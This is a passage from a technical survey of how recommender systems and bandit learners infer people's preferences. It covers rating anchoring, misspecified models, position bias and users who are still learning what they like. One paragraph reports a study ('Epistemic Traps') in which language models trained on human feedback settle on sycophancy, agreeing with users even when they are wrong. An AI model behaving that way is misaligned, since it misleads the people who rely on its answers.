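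Zhao considers a different kind of partial record, in which people see some earlier actions more often than others. For example, a site might display purchases more often than decisions not to buy. People can correct for this if they know how likely the site is to display each type of action. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people bought a product, and the site displays each purchase with probability 0.8 and each decision not to buy with probability 0.2. On average it shows 320 purchases and 120 decisions not to buy, so it looks as if 73% of people bought. Dividing each count by its display probability, a method called inverse-probability weighting, recovers the original 400 and 600.

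If people can also see whose action is missing, they can learn from the gap. When the site always displays purchases and never displays refusals, anyone missing must have refused. People can therefore still learn when one type of action is never shown, as long as the others are shown often enough. Zhao proves that people then eventually make the best choices if their private signals are strong enough to prevent ordinary cascades.

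The correction can fail when people are even slightly wrong about the display rule. If they believe that the site displays every purchase when it leaves out a tiny fraction, they interpret each gap as a definite refusal, and they keep making this mistake however long the process runs. Zhao shows that arbitrarily small errors about the display rule can cause lasting failures of this type. Some display rules may tolerate small errors, but no single margin of error is safe for all of them.

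### Ratings drawn towards a number

In the models of reviews described so far, people report their experience honestly once they have had it. Cosley and colleagues tested this with MovieLens users in *Is seeing believing?* (2003) by asking them to re-rate films. Users who saw no prediction mostly gave consistent ratings. When the site displayed a "prediction" one star above or below the original rating, users' new ratings tended to shift in the same direction. Users could, however, detect that a system was manipulating its predictions.

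These users were remembering films they had seen some time ago, so they may have used the prediction to fill gaps in their memory. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Adomavicius and colleagues, removed this explanation by having people rate something they had only just watched. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from one to five stars. Most of them also saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars:

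| When and how the prediction appeared | Average rating if it was 1.5 | Average rating if it was 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as still in development | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average rating of 3.22. The prediction had about the same effect whether people saw it before or after the episode, so it probably influenced how they formed their rating rather than how they experienced the episode. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers described the system as unfinished. People therefore seem to treat a credible prediction as information about how much they liked something, even when they have just seen it for themselves, rather than moving towards any number they are shown.

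The second experiment used a working recommender with 197 people. The researchers raised or lowered its predictions by 1.5 stars, and ratings in the two groups differed by about half a star after adjusting for differences in the programmes people watched. Unaltered predictions had no measurable effect on average. In the third experiment, 61 people each rated 40 jokes shown with predictions that the researchers had left unchanged or moved by up to 1.5 stars. The average shift in ratings was roughly proportional to the change in the prediction.

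The first two experiments imply that ratings move by about 0.2 stars for each star added to the prediction. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews a larger set of studies of films, television, songs and jokes, and gives a typical figure of about 0.35. In experiments where people named a price for songs, one extra star in the prediction also raised the price by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first.

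Anchoring also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied 101,281 comments on a news site, randomly giving some of them a single positive or negative vote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote for a comment with an artificial positive vote, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Artificial negative votes had no lasting effect, because other readers tended to offset them with positive votes. Raising a displayed score can therefore have a more lasting effect than lowering it, at least for public votes, where readers may want to defend someone they think was treated unfairly.

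Adomavicius and colleagues report that none of seven ways of showing a predicted rating eliminated the bias, although graphical displays reduced it when people answered in numbers. Showing the average rating of other users produced about as much bias as showing a personal prediction, and showing both together produced no more bias than showing either alone. Lists of top recommendations without ratings caused no detectable bias, so a service can avoid this distortion by recommending films without showing the numbers.

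Anchoring also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. If ratings move 0.35 stars for every one-star change in the prediction, then a prediction that is one star too high raises the rating by 0.35 stars and appears to be only 0.65 stars too high. A service that judges its predictions by later ratings will underestimate its errors by about a third. It could also appear to improve by displaying its predictions more prominently.

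### Partial and complete copying

Whether anchoring prevents learning depends on whether people put any weight at all on their own experience. Suppose a film is worth q to everyone, and the service displays the average m of all ratings so far. Each person gives the rating

$$\alpha m + (1 - \alpha)\,q$$

where α is the weight on the displayed average. If the current average is wrong by e, the next rating is wrong by αe. Adding it to n earlier ratings changes the error of the average to

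$$e\left(1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{n+1}\right)$$

As long as α is below 1, each rating reduces the error a little, and the average converges to q. But after many ratings the remaining error is roughly proportional to n^−(1−α), which shrinks very slowly when α is large. The table gives the share of the first rating's error that remains if nobody after the first person makes any random errors:

| Weight on the displayed average | After 1,000 ratings | After a million ratings |
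|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 35% | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 27% | 7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 80%, it would take about 14 billion ratings to reduce the error to 1%. With complete copying, each new rating equals the current average, so the average stays at whatever number the service starts with. The service then can't learn q from any amount of data, because the ratings would be the same for any film.

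Slow convergence is enough to cause mistakes. Suppose film A is worth 3.5 stars but its first rating is 2.5, while film B is worth 3 stars and starts at 4. If people put 80% weight on the displayed average, each film needs about 1,500 ratings before A's average overtakes B's. A greedy service, which always shows the film with the higher average, would keep showing B, so A would never get the ratings it needs. A service that showed both films equally often would still rank them wrongly for a long time.

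### Correcting for the pull

A service that knows α can subtract the displayed number's influence from each rating, so it doesn't have to wait for the average to converge. Suppose it displays 4 stars, α is 0.8 and a person gives 3.8. The displayed number accounts for 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 of this rating. The remaining 0.6 is 20% of her own valuation, so her valuation is 3.

If the ratings contain random noise, dividing by 0.2 also multiplies that noise by five, so the service needs 25 times as many ratings for the same precision. With α = 0.35, it needs only about 2.4 times as many.

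If the service doesn't know α, a rating of 3.8 next to a displayed 4 has many explanations. The film could be worth 3 with α = 0.8, or 3.6 with α = 0.5, or 3.8 with no anchoring at all. More ratings next to the same number won't distinguish between these, so the service has to show different numbers for the same film. If people give an average of 2.2 when it displays 2, then lowering the displayed number by 2 stars lowered the ratings by 1.6, so α is 0.8 and the film is worth 3. The experiments that randomly raised and lowered predictions measured α in essentially this way. Comparing different films is less reliable, because a film with a high average may get high new ratings simply because it is good.

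*Contextual Bandit with Herding Effects* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes this kind of rating in a bandit problem. A person's true valuation of a film is a weighted sum of its features, as in the linear model, and her rating mixes this valuation with the film's past ratings in unknown proportions. The paper's algorithm, TS-Conf, is a version of Thompson sampling that estimates the mixing weight α and the amount of noise along with her taste.

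Their upper bound on regret has two parts, both multiplied by 1/(1 − α). One grows roughly with √T, as in an ordinary bandit problem. The other is the sum of the remaining uncertainty about α over all rounds. The multiplier is 5 when α = 0.8 and 100 when α = 0.99, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1, because ratings contain less and less information about taste. Xu and colleagues also prove that regret is linear if the total uncertainty about α grows in proportion to T even for the best possible estimator. The algorithm's success therefore depends on whether it can estimate from the data how much people copy.

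In tests based on data from Amazon Music, MovieLens, Yelp and Google Maps, TS-Conf had lower regret than standard algorithms that treat ratings as people's true opinions. It also did better than one of those algorithms after Xu and colleagues had adapted it to allow for herding. The model assumes that α is the same for every film and never changes. The laboratory experiments suggest this is too simple, since people moved much less towards a prediction when they had reason to distrust the system that made it.

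## Wrong assumptions about behaviour that the data never contradict

A service can correct for anchoring only if its human model includes anchoring. If the model leaves out something that affects behaviour, the service may never discover the mistake. Its actions are based on the model and also determine which data it gets, so it can end up collecting only data that fit the model.

### The film on top

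Suppose a service lists two films, one above the other. In the lower position, 50% of people click on film A and 60% click on film B. The top position adds 20 percentage points to either film's click rate. The service's model of human behaviour leaves out position and treats the click rate as a measure of how much people like a film.

| Order | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Film that looks better |
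|---|---|---|---|
| A on top | 70% | 60% | A |
| B on top | 50% | 80% | B |

If the service starts with A on top, it records a click rate of 70% for A and 60% for B, so it keeps A there, and every later click rate matches its estimate. Swapping the films would expose the error. If it starts with B on top, it keeps B there, which is the right order, but it estimates B's lead at 30 points instead of 10. Either starting order persists because the position effect is larger than the real gap. If B were better by more than 20 points, it would get more clicks than A even from the lower place.

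A greedy learner with a correct model can get stuck because it stops showing the better film. Here both films are on the screen in every round, but always in the same positions. Total clicks would not reveal the problem either, since both orders produce 130 clicks per 100 people. The mistake matters when the service has to choose one film, for instance to advertise in an email, because it would choose A and lose 10 clicks per 100 people.

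Occasionally swapping the films doesn't correct the ranking if the service still ignores position. If B is on top in 10% of rounds, A's average click rate is 68% and B's is 62%, so A still looks better. B looks better only if it is on top in more than a quarter of rounds. If each film is on top half the time, the averages are 60% for A and 70% for B, and the service gets the gap exactly right even though its model still wrongly ignores position.

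### From correct beliefs to best-fitting ones

In game theory, Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe a situation in which every player acts optimally given their beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens, so no player ever sees evidence against them, but they may be wrong about situations that never arise. The service that always puts A on top is in this position, because it is right about both click rates but wrong about how swapping the positions would change them.

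Once the service swaps the films in 10% of rounds, its beliefs no longer fit everything it observes. Its model gives A a single click rate, while A really has two. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, extend the idea to such cases by requiring only that beliefs fit the data as well as the model allows. Let σ(a) be the share of rounds in which the learner takes action a, and Q(y|a) the true probability that people respond with y. An account θ is the learner's model with particular numbers filled in, and it gives that response the probability Q_θ(y|a). The best-fitting accounts are

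$$\Theta^*(\sigma) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_a \sigma(a) \sum_y Q(y \mid a)\,\ln\frac{Q(y \mid a)}{Q_\theta(y \mid a)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the account predicts the responses to action a exactly and grows as the predictions get worse. The weights σ(a) make the best fit depend on the learner's behaviour. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, every action the learner uses is optimal under some belief that assigns probability only to best-fitting accounts. The equilibrium is named partly after the statistician Robert Berk, who showed in 1966 that a Bayesian learner with a wrong model and data from a fixed distribution ends up believing the accounts with the smallest divergence.

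For the service that ignores position, the best-fitting estimate for each film is its average click rate. If A is on top in a share s of rounds, these averages are 50 + 20s for A and 80 − 20s for B. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), an earlier draft of the same work, stresses that a learner with a wrong model can hold false beliefs that depend on its own actions, even if it never stops experimenting.

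### Settling, cycling and escaping

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) surveys what happens to such learners over time. If the learner settles on one action, that action must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but the reverse is not always true. With finitely many actions and responses, a learner that starts close to the best-fitting accounts for an action will reliably settle on that action if and only if it is the only optimal one under all of those accounts. Both orders of the two films meet this condition, so the service's starting point can decide which order lasts.

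Some learners never settle, as in a 1991 example by Nyarko. A seller can charge 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher one, so the lower price brings in more revenue, 68 against 20. The seller believes that sales follow a straight line, α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true values are α = 42 and β = 4, which the seller has ruled out.

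1. While it charges 2, the only line it can believe that fits sales of 34 has α = 40 and β = 3. This line predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so the seller raises its price.
2. At 10 it sells only 2 units. All the lines that fit this make the lower price look better. With α = 35 and β = 3.3, for example, the seller expects revenue of 57 at the lower price and 20 at the higher one, so it goes back to charging 2.

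The seller never stops changing the price, but the share of rounds at the higher price converges to 1/36. The seller therefore loses about 1.33 per round on average, or 2% of the best revenue, even though it tries both prices infinitely often. The two films that kept overtaking each other because of private taste follow the same pattern, since the platform's model ignored who chose each film.

A learner can also abandon a true belief. Esponda and Pouzo give an example from later work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, which can be adapted to a film service. Suppose the service wants to know whether a banner raises the chance that someone watches a film by 20 percentage points or by 60. It tests the banner on some people, and tests less as it becomes more certain. It looks only at the overall viewing rate, and assumes that 10% of people watch without a banner. In fact, 12% watch without one, and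 the banner adds 20 points.

When the service is nearly certain of the right answer, 20 points, it might show the banner to only 2% of people. The overall viewing rate is then 12.4%. The service predicts 10.4% if the effect is 20 points and 11.2% if it is 60. Both predictions are too low, but the second is closer, so the service moves towards the false answer. Once it is nearly certain of 60 points, it again shows the banner to few people, and the results keep supporting 60. A smaller error in the assumed base rate of 10% would not prevent this, because the service runs even smaller tests as it becomes more certain. Comparing people who saw the banner with people who didn't would prevent it, because the service would no longer need to assume a base rate.

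In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to language models trained on human feedback. Their learner cannot distinguish approval from accuracy. Depending on the rewards, it either settles on sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) or keeps switching between sycophancy and other behaviour. Experiments on six model families produced the predicted patterns, but they measured only the models' behaviour, so they are weak evidence that a false belief about approval caused it.

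### Small errors about other people

In the banner example, a small error determines the conclusion because the data hardly depend any more on what the service is trying to learn. The same can happen when people learn mostly from each other. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) studies a large population with varied tastes. Each person gets one private impression of, say, a film's quality, and in every later round sees only whether one randomly chosen person watches it. If people know how tastes are distributed, they eventually learn the quality. But for any level of quality, there are arbitrarily small errors about tastes that would make almost everyone certain of that level, whatever the film's true quality.

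A simplified version, in which people see what everyone did in each round, shows how this happens. Quality lies between 0 and 1. If everyone believes it is x, 31 + 38x per cent of them watch the film, but people think the formula is 30 + 40x, so their predictions are never off by more than one percentage point. Suppose the true quality is 0.9 and people's first impressions are right. They expect 66% to watch, but only 65.2% do, so they use their formula to lower their estimate to 0.88. Then only 64.4% watch, and they lower it to 0.86. After 50 rounds the estimate is about 0.53, and it converges to 0.5, where the two formulas agree. If the true quality were 0.1, the estimate would rise to 0.5 in the same way.

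At 0.5, half the population watches the film, as everyone expects, so nobody has a reason to doubt the formula. A service could not infer quality from these viewing figures, because half the population watches every film, good or bad.

Not every error about tastes has such an extreme effect. Frick and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, people end up with one of finitely many beliefs, each of which covers a range of true qualities. If the list of possible qualities is finite, people still learn the truth as long as their error is below some margin, but this margin shrinks to zero as the list gets finer. So people who only need to know whether a film is good or bad can tolerate larger errors than people who want to know exactly how good it is.

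*Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2021) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. In its setting, with two possible truths, people with approximately correct models almost surely learn which one holds. This result relies on the assumption that behaviour always stays informative, meaning that whatever people currently believe, each truth makes some action more likely than it would be under the other.

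In the film example, suppose 20% of the people in each round know the film's true quality and act on it, and everyone is aware of this. If the true quality is 0.9, the others settle on about 0.82 instead of 0.5. If only 1% know, the others settle on about 0.56. Small errors therefore do little harm if enough of the behaviour still depends directly on the truth.

In Bohren and Hauser's model, larger errors can make people certain of something false or keep their beliefs from ever settling. People with different models may also disagree permanently, even though they all saw the same history. In one of the applications, people who overreact to evidence almost surely learn the truth from their own signals, but their beliefs may cycle forever when they learn from each other.

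More recent results also differ about how much small errors matter. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, consider information that passes through long chains of people who sometimes garble it. Someone who knows exactly how often this happens can learn the truth from enough chains, but with even slight uncertainty about the rate, no number of long chains is enough. By contrast, *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues in which a small error helps. For certain kinds of signals, people who slightly underestimate how much others know can learn efficiently where people with correct beliefs would not. A plausible reason is that they are slower to follow the crowd, so their choices reveal more of their own information.

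### What a learner can check without experimenting

Cycling and escaping both show up in the learner's own records. Whenever Nyarko's seller returns to the higher price after a long spell at the lower one, it sells far less than it expected. With a correct model, its price would have settled. In the film example, the estimate of quality falls for many rounds in a row, whereas a Bayesian with a correct model could not predict the direction of their next revision. A learner can check for repeated surprises and predictable revisions without changing what it does, but neither check works once it has settled on a false belief that correctly predicts everything it sees.

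A service that has sometimes swapped the positions of its two films can compare each film's click rate in both positions. If film A's rate is 70% on top and 50% below, the data contradict a model that ignores position, even if the swaps are rare. If A has always been on top, the service can't make this comparison. Adding position to the model doesn't help, because an appeal of 50% plus a position effect of 20 points fits A's clicks as well as an appeal of 70% and no position effect.

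The logs at least show whether this problem exists. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) tests for it by checking whether a network is connected. In the simplest version, each position is a point, and two positions are linked if the same item has appeared in both. If the links connect all the positions, the data identify how appealing the items are relative to each other. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that similar items can also link positions, provided the model assumes that similar items have similar appeal. Both results assume that the model has the right form, so passing the test does not show that the model includes every important cause.

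Hager and colleagues also explain why click models can get worse when trained on data from better rankings. Better rankings tend to keep items in fixed places, which removes the links. Even with enough links, a ranking policy can amplify a wrong model's errors if those errors are related to where items appear. To reduce this effect, they weight the data to offset unequal exposure. In the two-film example with 10% swaps, giving both positions equal weight changes the averages from 68% and 62% to 60% and 70%, which restores the true gap. Weighting cannot help if the service has never swapped the films, because there are no observations of the swapped order to weight.

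In that case the service has to intervene. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) explains why random swaps work. If a coin toss decides which of two items goes on top, the items in both places are equally appealing on average, so any difference in clicks comes from position. For the two films, the top place would average 75% and the lower place 55%, so the position effect is 20 points. Shuffling whole lists would give the same information but would make the rankings much worse for users. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) therefore only makes random swaps between the top place and lower ones.

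Sometimes a learner needs a better interpretation of its data rather than more data. In the model of *Learning to Unlearn* (2025), people can pay to replace a wrong interpretation of others' choices with the correct one, and a small subsidy can sharply raise the chance that a mistaken cascade ends. This requires that someone already knows the correct interpretation. A service that does not know what its model leaves out has to guess which causes to vary. For example, if it always gives film A a larger picture than film B, swapping their positions will not reveal the effect of picture size, because A has the larger picture in both positions.

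## People who are still learning what they like

Human models can also leave out the person's inexperience. Someone who has seen only thrillers may keep asking for thrillers, even though she would prefer documentaries if she tried them. Her latent reward is fixed, but her choices follow her current estimate of it, which depends on what she has watched. A service that decides what she watches therefore affects what she knows about her taste, and so what her later choices can reveal.

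### Helping someone when only she sees the reward

In Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, the learner observes a person's requests but never her rewards. It can carry out the option she requests or another.

Helping her would be easy if she already knew her tastes. Suppose two films are worth 0.7 and 0.5 to her, and in every round she asks for the better one with probability 0.6. A learner that always plays her most frequent request soon settles on the better film. However many rounds follow, its total expected regret is at most

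$$\frac{0.7 - 0.5}{\bigl(\sqrt{0.6} - \sqrt{0.4}\bigr)^2} \approx 10$$

The same rule can fail permanently if she is still learning. Suppose she knows that film B is worth 0.5 but has never seen film A, which people like with probability 0.7. She asks for A first, and after that for whichever film has the higher average so far. With probability 0.3 she dislikes A, so she asks for B next. Each film then has one request, and if the learner breaks the tie in favour of the latest request, it plays B. She learns nothing new about A, so she keeps asking for B and the learner keeps playing it, which gives her 0.2 less per round on average than A would. The learner counts every request for B as new evidence, although they all result from her disliking A once.

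She could also have got stuck on her own, like any greedy learner. To prevent this, the learner has to make sure she tries every film. It can reserve some rounds for exploration, such as rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and play her most frequent request in the rest. These exploratory rounds never stop, but they make up only 1,000 of the first million. Chan and colleagues prove that average regret then goes to zero, provided she requests the film with the best average so far more often than any other. Her averages converge to the true values because she keeps seeing every film, and her random errors don't change which film she requests most.

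### A poor strategy that is easy to help

Now suppose she follows the win-stay-lose-shift rule. If she liked the last film, she asks for it again, and if she didn't, she asks for a different one. On her own, choosing between a film she likes 70% of the time and one she likes 50% of the time, she would spend 37.5% of rounds on the worse film and lose an average of 0.075 per round forever.

With help, she can do as well as the best possible bandit algorithm. After the learner plays A, she asks for A again if she liked it and for something else if she didn't. The learner can therefore work out every reward from her requests, even though she doesn't intend to reveal it, and feed the rewards to any bandit algorithm. It doesn't have to do what she asks. So how well someone chooses alone is a poor guide to how well a learner can help her.

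Chan and colleagues also give a general limit in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose each of N options is equally likely at first to be the best, and the learner picks a wrong one in round t with probability at most f(t). Her requests up to that round must then contain at least

$$(1 - f(t))\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which option is best. For 1,000 films and a 10% chance of error this is about 8 bits, so the learner needs at least eight requests if each reveals only whether she liked the last film. Her requests also can't contain more information about the best film than her own experience does. However cleverly the learner interprets them, it can't make up for films she has never seen.

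In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to help people who followed various strategies. With help, win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5. The best unassisted strategy, a near-optimal calculation called the Gittins index, had 3.2. The table shows how much help changed the total reward over the 50 rounds:

| How the simulated person chooses | Learner knows her strategy | Learner assumes she knows the rewards and errs at random |
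|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Noisy optimism about uncertain options | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the learner assumed that she already knew the rewards, the results were worse than with no help in four of the five cases. (The loss of 0.71 in the last row came from imperfect training.) But a wrong model of how she learns can still help. A learner that assumed she used the first strategy in the table improved the results of all four imperfect strategies.

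In another version, the learner could either act itself or let the person act. It first tried all the options so that the person could form an opinion, then watched what she chose, and then stuck with her favourite. A learner trained to help someone who already knew the rewards skipped the first stage.

Current AI assistants seem to neglect this stage as well. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) tested five frontier models with simulated shoppers who might be unable to state a preference until the assistant had given them examples or explanations. No model exceeded 56% accuracy after five turns. The models could find suitable items, but the shoppers learned too little about what they wanted.

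### What vanishing regret reveals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer that can only watch. If it copies the last choice of a person whose average regret goes to zero, its total loss is at most 1 more than hers, because it repeats each of her losses one round later and loses at most 1 on its first guess. When there are several situations, it copies her last action in each, and the extra loss is at most the number of situations.

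The other rewards may remain unknown. If she always picks the first of two options, rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 fit her choices as well as rewards of 1 and 0, so any estimate is off by at least 0.25 in one of these cases.

The results are better for a person who chooses by the softmax rule, using estimates that converge to the true rewards. The total error of her estimates over T rounds is at most f(T), which has to grow more slowly than T. The observer calculates the share p_t(a) of earlier rounds in which she chose each of the K options, and reverses the softmax formula:

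$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln p_t(a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{b}\ln p_t(b)\right)$$

This sets the average reward to zero, since choices can't reveal a constant added to every option. Once she has tried everything, the error for any option in round t is, with probability at least 1 − ε, at most

$$\frac{2}{\kappa\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K(T-1)/\varepsilon)}{t-1}} + \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}$$

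The first term comes from randomness in her choices and the second from her early mistakes. Both contain κ, the smallest share or long-run probability of any option, so the bound is weak if she hardly ever chooses one of the options.

Suppose two films differ in reward by 1, f(t) is √t and the observer watches for a million rounds. If β is 1, the person picks the worse film about 27% of the time, and with 95% confidence the observer's error is at most about 0.05. If β is 5, she picks it only 0.7% of the time, and the bound rises to about 0.5. She reveals her other preferences only because she never stops choosing worse films, so she keeps losing reward, unlike the first kind of person.

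Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer can do better if it only has to predict a softmax person's long-run choice probabilities. They expect the total error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, to be of order β√(KT), with no penalty for rarely chosen options. A second conjecture extends this to several situations, with a bound that still grows with √T. Either result would guarantee that the observer's average loss from acting on its estimates goes to zero. It is also open whether their results hold when the person sees noisy rewards, as a filmgoer presumably does.

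Vanishing regret reveals much more if a single unknown number determines the value of every option. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) used this to infer how much advertisers value a click. Suppose an advertiser regularly pays 300 coins for ten extra clicks but turns down ten more for 400. If her regret is low, a click is probably worth between 30 and 40 coins to her. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) points out that the aim of this approach is to find a set of values that could explain the behaviour.

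Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, checked the assumption on 120 people who were randomly assigned a value per click and bid in 1,500 simulated auctions over 25 minutes. In the second half, the people with the highest value earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Those with the lowest value earned less than half of what their best fixed bid would have earned, mainly because they bid too much. With such low values, they should have kept losing auctions, and Nisan and Noti suggest that they found this frustrating. Estimates that assumed low regret were at least as accurate as estimates from standard economic methods, but both were poor for people with low values. So an observer can't safely assume that everyone's regret is small, even after hundreds of rounds.

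### What the way she learns reveals

Someone who tries an option and then drops it reveals more than someone who never tries it, because the time she takes to drop it depends on how bad it is. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) use this delay to estimate rewards from her choices alone, a task they call the inverse bandit problem.

In their simplest case, the person plans for T rounds and tries all remaining options in turn. After n tries of each, she drops any option whose average is below the best average by at least

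$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

An observer that knows this rule can estimate the gap between the averages from when she drops a film, because the gap has only just reached the threshold at that point. With T = 10,000, dropping a film after 295 tries implies a gap of about 0.5, and dropping it after 115 tries implies about 0.8. A similar method works for a person who follows UCB1. If the observer knows the form of the rule but not its constants, it can still learn the ratios between gaps, such as that one film is twice as far below the best as another.

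The observer does need to know the rule. Suppose she instead picks at random for a fixed number of rounds and then stays with the film that had the best average. Her average regret can still go to zero, but when she drops the other films doesn't depend on how good they are. Guo and colleagues also show that counting how often she chose each film isn't enough, even if she follows an efficient strategy whose general type the observer knows.

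They prove that no method can reduce the error for a film faster than about 1/√n, where n is the number of times she tries it. The error of their own estimates shrinks almost this fast, so the observer does nearly as well as if it had seen her rewards. But in T rounds, an efficient person tries a bad film only about ln T times. Halving the error for that film takes four times as many tries, which means T⁴ rounds instead of T, or a trillion instead of a thousand. The observer would learn faster if she explored more, but then she would lose more reward.

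An observer may instead want to know what she currently believes, since her beliefs determine her next choice. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) infer these beliefs for people whose chance of choosing an option is about equal to the probability they assign to its being the best, as in Thompson sampling. Her choice probabilities then depend on how much better she thinks one option is than another and on how uncertain she is. The observer can calculate her uncertainty from how many times she has tried each option, if it knows how uncertain she was at the start and how noisy her experiences are.

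Suppose her initial beliefs and her experiences both have a standard deviation of 1, and she picks film A over film B 80% of the time. If she has seen A 8 times and B 3 times, one version of the method implies that she thinks A is better by about 0.70. If she has seen them 99 and 24 times, the same 80% implies a gap of only 0.25, because a smaller difference is enough to convince someone with more experience. The softmax rule with a fixed β would give the same gap in both cases.

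The method becomes unreliable once she has nearly made up her mind. With 99 and 24 viewings, the estimated gap is 0.70 if she chooses A 99% of the time and 0.93 if she chooses it 99.9% of the time. The same 0.9-point change from 50% to 50.9% would alter the estimate by less than 0.01. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which she is reasonably likely to choose either option. They also need to see many choices while her beliefs stay the same, since they can't work out a probability from a single choice.

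### People who accept or reject while exploring

A film service usually can't decide what someone watches, but it can recommend a film and see whether she accepts. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, study a person who explores in this setting. For each option she has an average reward so far and a margin of error around it. If she has accepted option i n_i times and all options n times, the margin in the simplest version is

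$$\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha \ln n}{n_i}}$$

where a larger α makes her more willing to explore. She rejects an option only if its highest plausible value is no better than the lowest plausible value of another. Acceptance could therefore mean that she likes a film or that she isn't sure yet. A rejection is more informative, but an early one may be based on a few unlucky experiences.

The learner can't check whether a rejection was a mistake, because it never sees her rewards. It has to wait until she is experienced enough to trust. After n acceptances, the true value of a given option lies outside her margin with probability at most about 2/n^α. To keep the total chance of such an error across K options below δ, the learner needs

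$$n = \left(\frac{2K}{\delta}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

acceptances. It collects them by recommending one option until she rejects it and then moving on to the next. After that, it recommends whichever remaining option she has accepted least often and drops each option the first time she rejects it, until only one is left.

With 20 films and α = 1, the first phase takes 4,000 acceptances for a 1% chance of error and 40,000 for 0.1%. A learner that saw the rewards would need only about 50% more rounds for the same improvement, because the number it needs grows with ln(1/δ), where δ is the chance of error. Yao and colleagues prove that a learner that doesn't see the rewards can't avoid growth of roughly 1/δ when α = 1. Someone who is keener to explore is much easier to learn from. With α = 2, the first phase needs 63 acceptances for a 1% chance of error, although the second phase takes longer.

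The researchers simulated 1,000 people choosing among 20 options, with a target error of 1%. Their method found the best option every time, after an average of about 4,000 recommendations. A leading algorithm that treated acceptances as ordinary rewards stopped after about 3,200 but was wrong 5.3% of the time.

In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022), a service shows a person two items and records which one she picks. She can judge an item reliably only if she has already tried similar ones, which can create a vicious circle. If the service shows her few documentaries, she may turn down even one she would love because she can't judge it reliably, and the service then shows her even fewer. The paper's algorithm breaks the circle by recommending varied items until her comparisons are accurate enough to use.

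The algorithm's regret grows at most roughly as T^(1/2+γ), where γ is larger for people who learn more slowly or explore more erratically. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million rounds is 1,000 if γ is 0 and about 32,000 if γ is 0.25. If γ reaches 0.5, a person's estimates of her own preferences may never converge to the truth, and the service can't learn those preferences from her choices either.

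### When a beginner reveals more than an expert

A person's inexperience can also help the learner. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of someone with two buttons. The first usually delivers an apple and the second a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. The learner sees which button she presses and which fruit she gets, and has to infer which fruit she prefers.

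If ε is 50%, the buttons are equivalent. An expert knows this and presses them at random, which reveals nothing about her taste. A beginner tends to press a button again if it gives her a fruit she likes, and to switch if it doesn't. She wrongly thinks the button caused the result, but her choices show which fruit she likes. If the buttons nearly always work as intended, the expert reveals more.

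Watching a beginner can resolve ambiguities about a reward that no amount of expert behaviour would settle. Giles and Chan took four rewards that differed only by potential shaping, so a softmax expert would behave identically under all of them. Watching the expert left each reward with a probability of 25%. When they simulated a fairly careful beginner instead, with β = 5, the probability of the true reward approached 100% over 500 attempts at the task.

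Adding ten points to every film's reward doesn't change an expert's choices. But a beginner who expects a reward of zero from films she hasn't seen will probably stay with the first one if every film is worth about ten, and keep trying new ones if every film is worth about minus ten. An observer who knows what she expected at the start can therefore infer the overall level of the rewards from her early choices.

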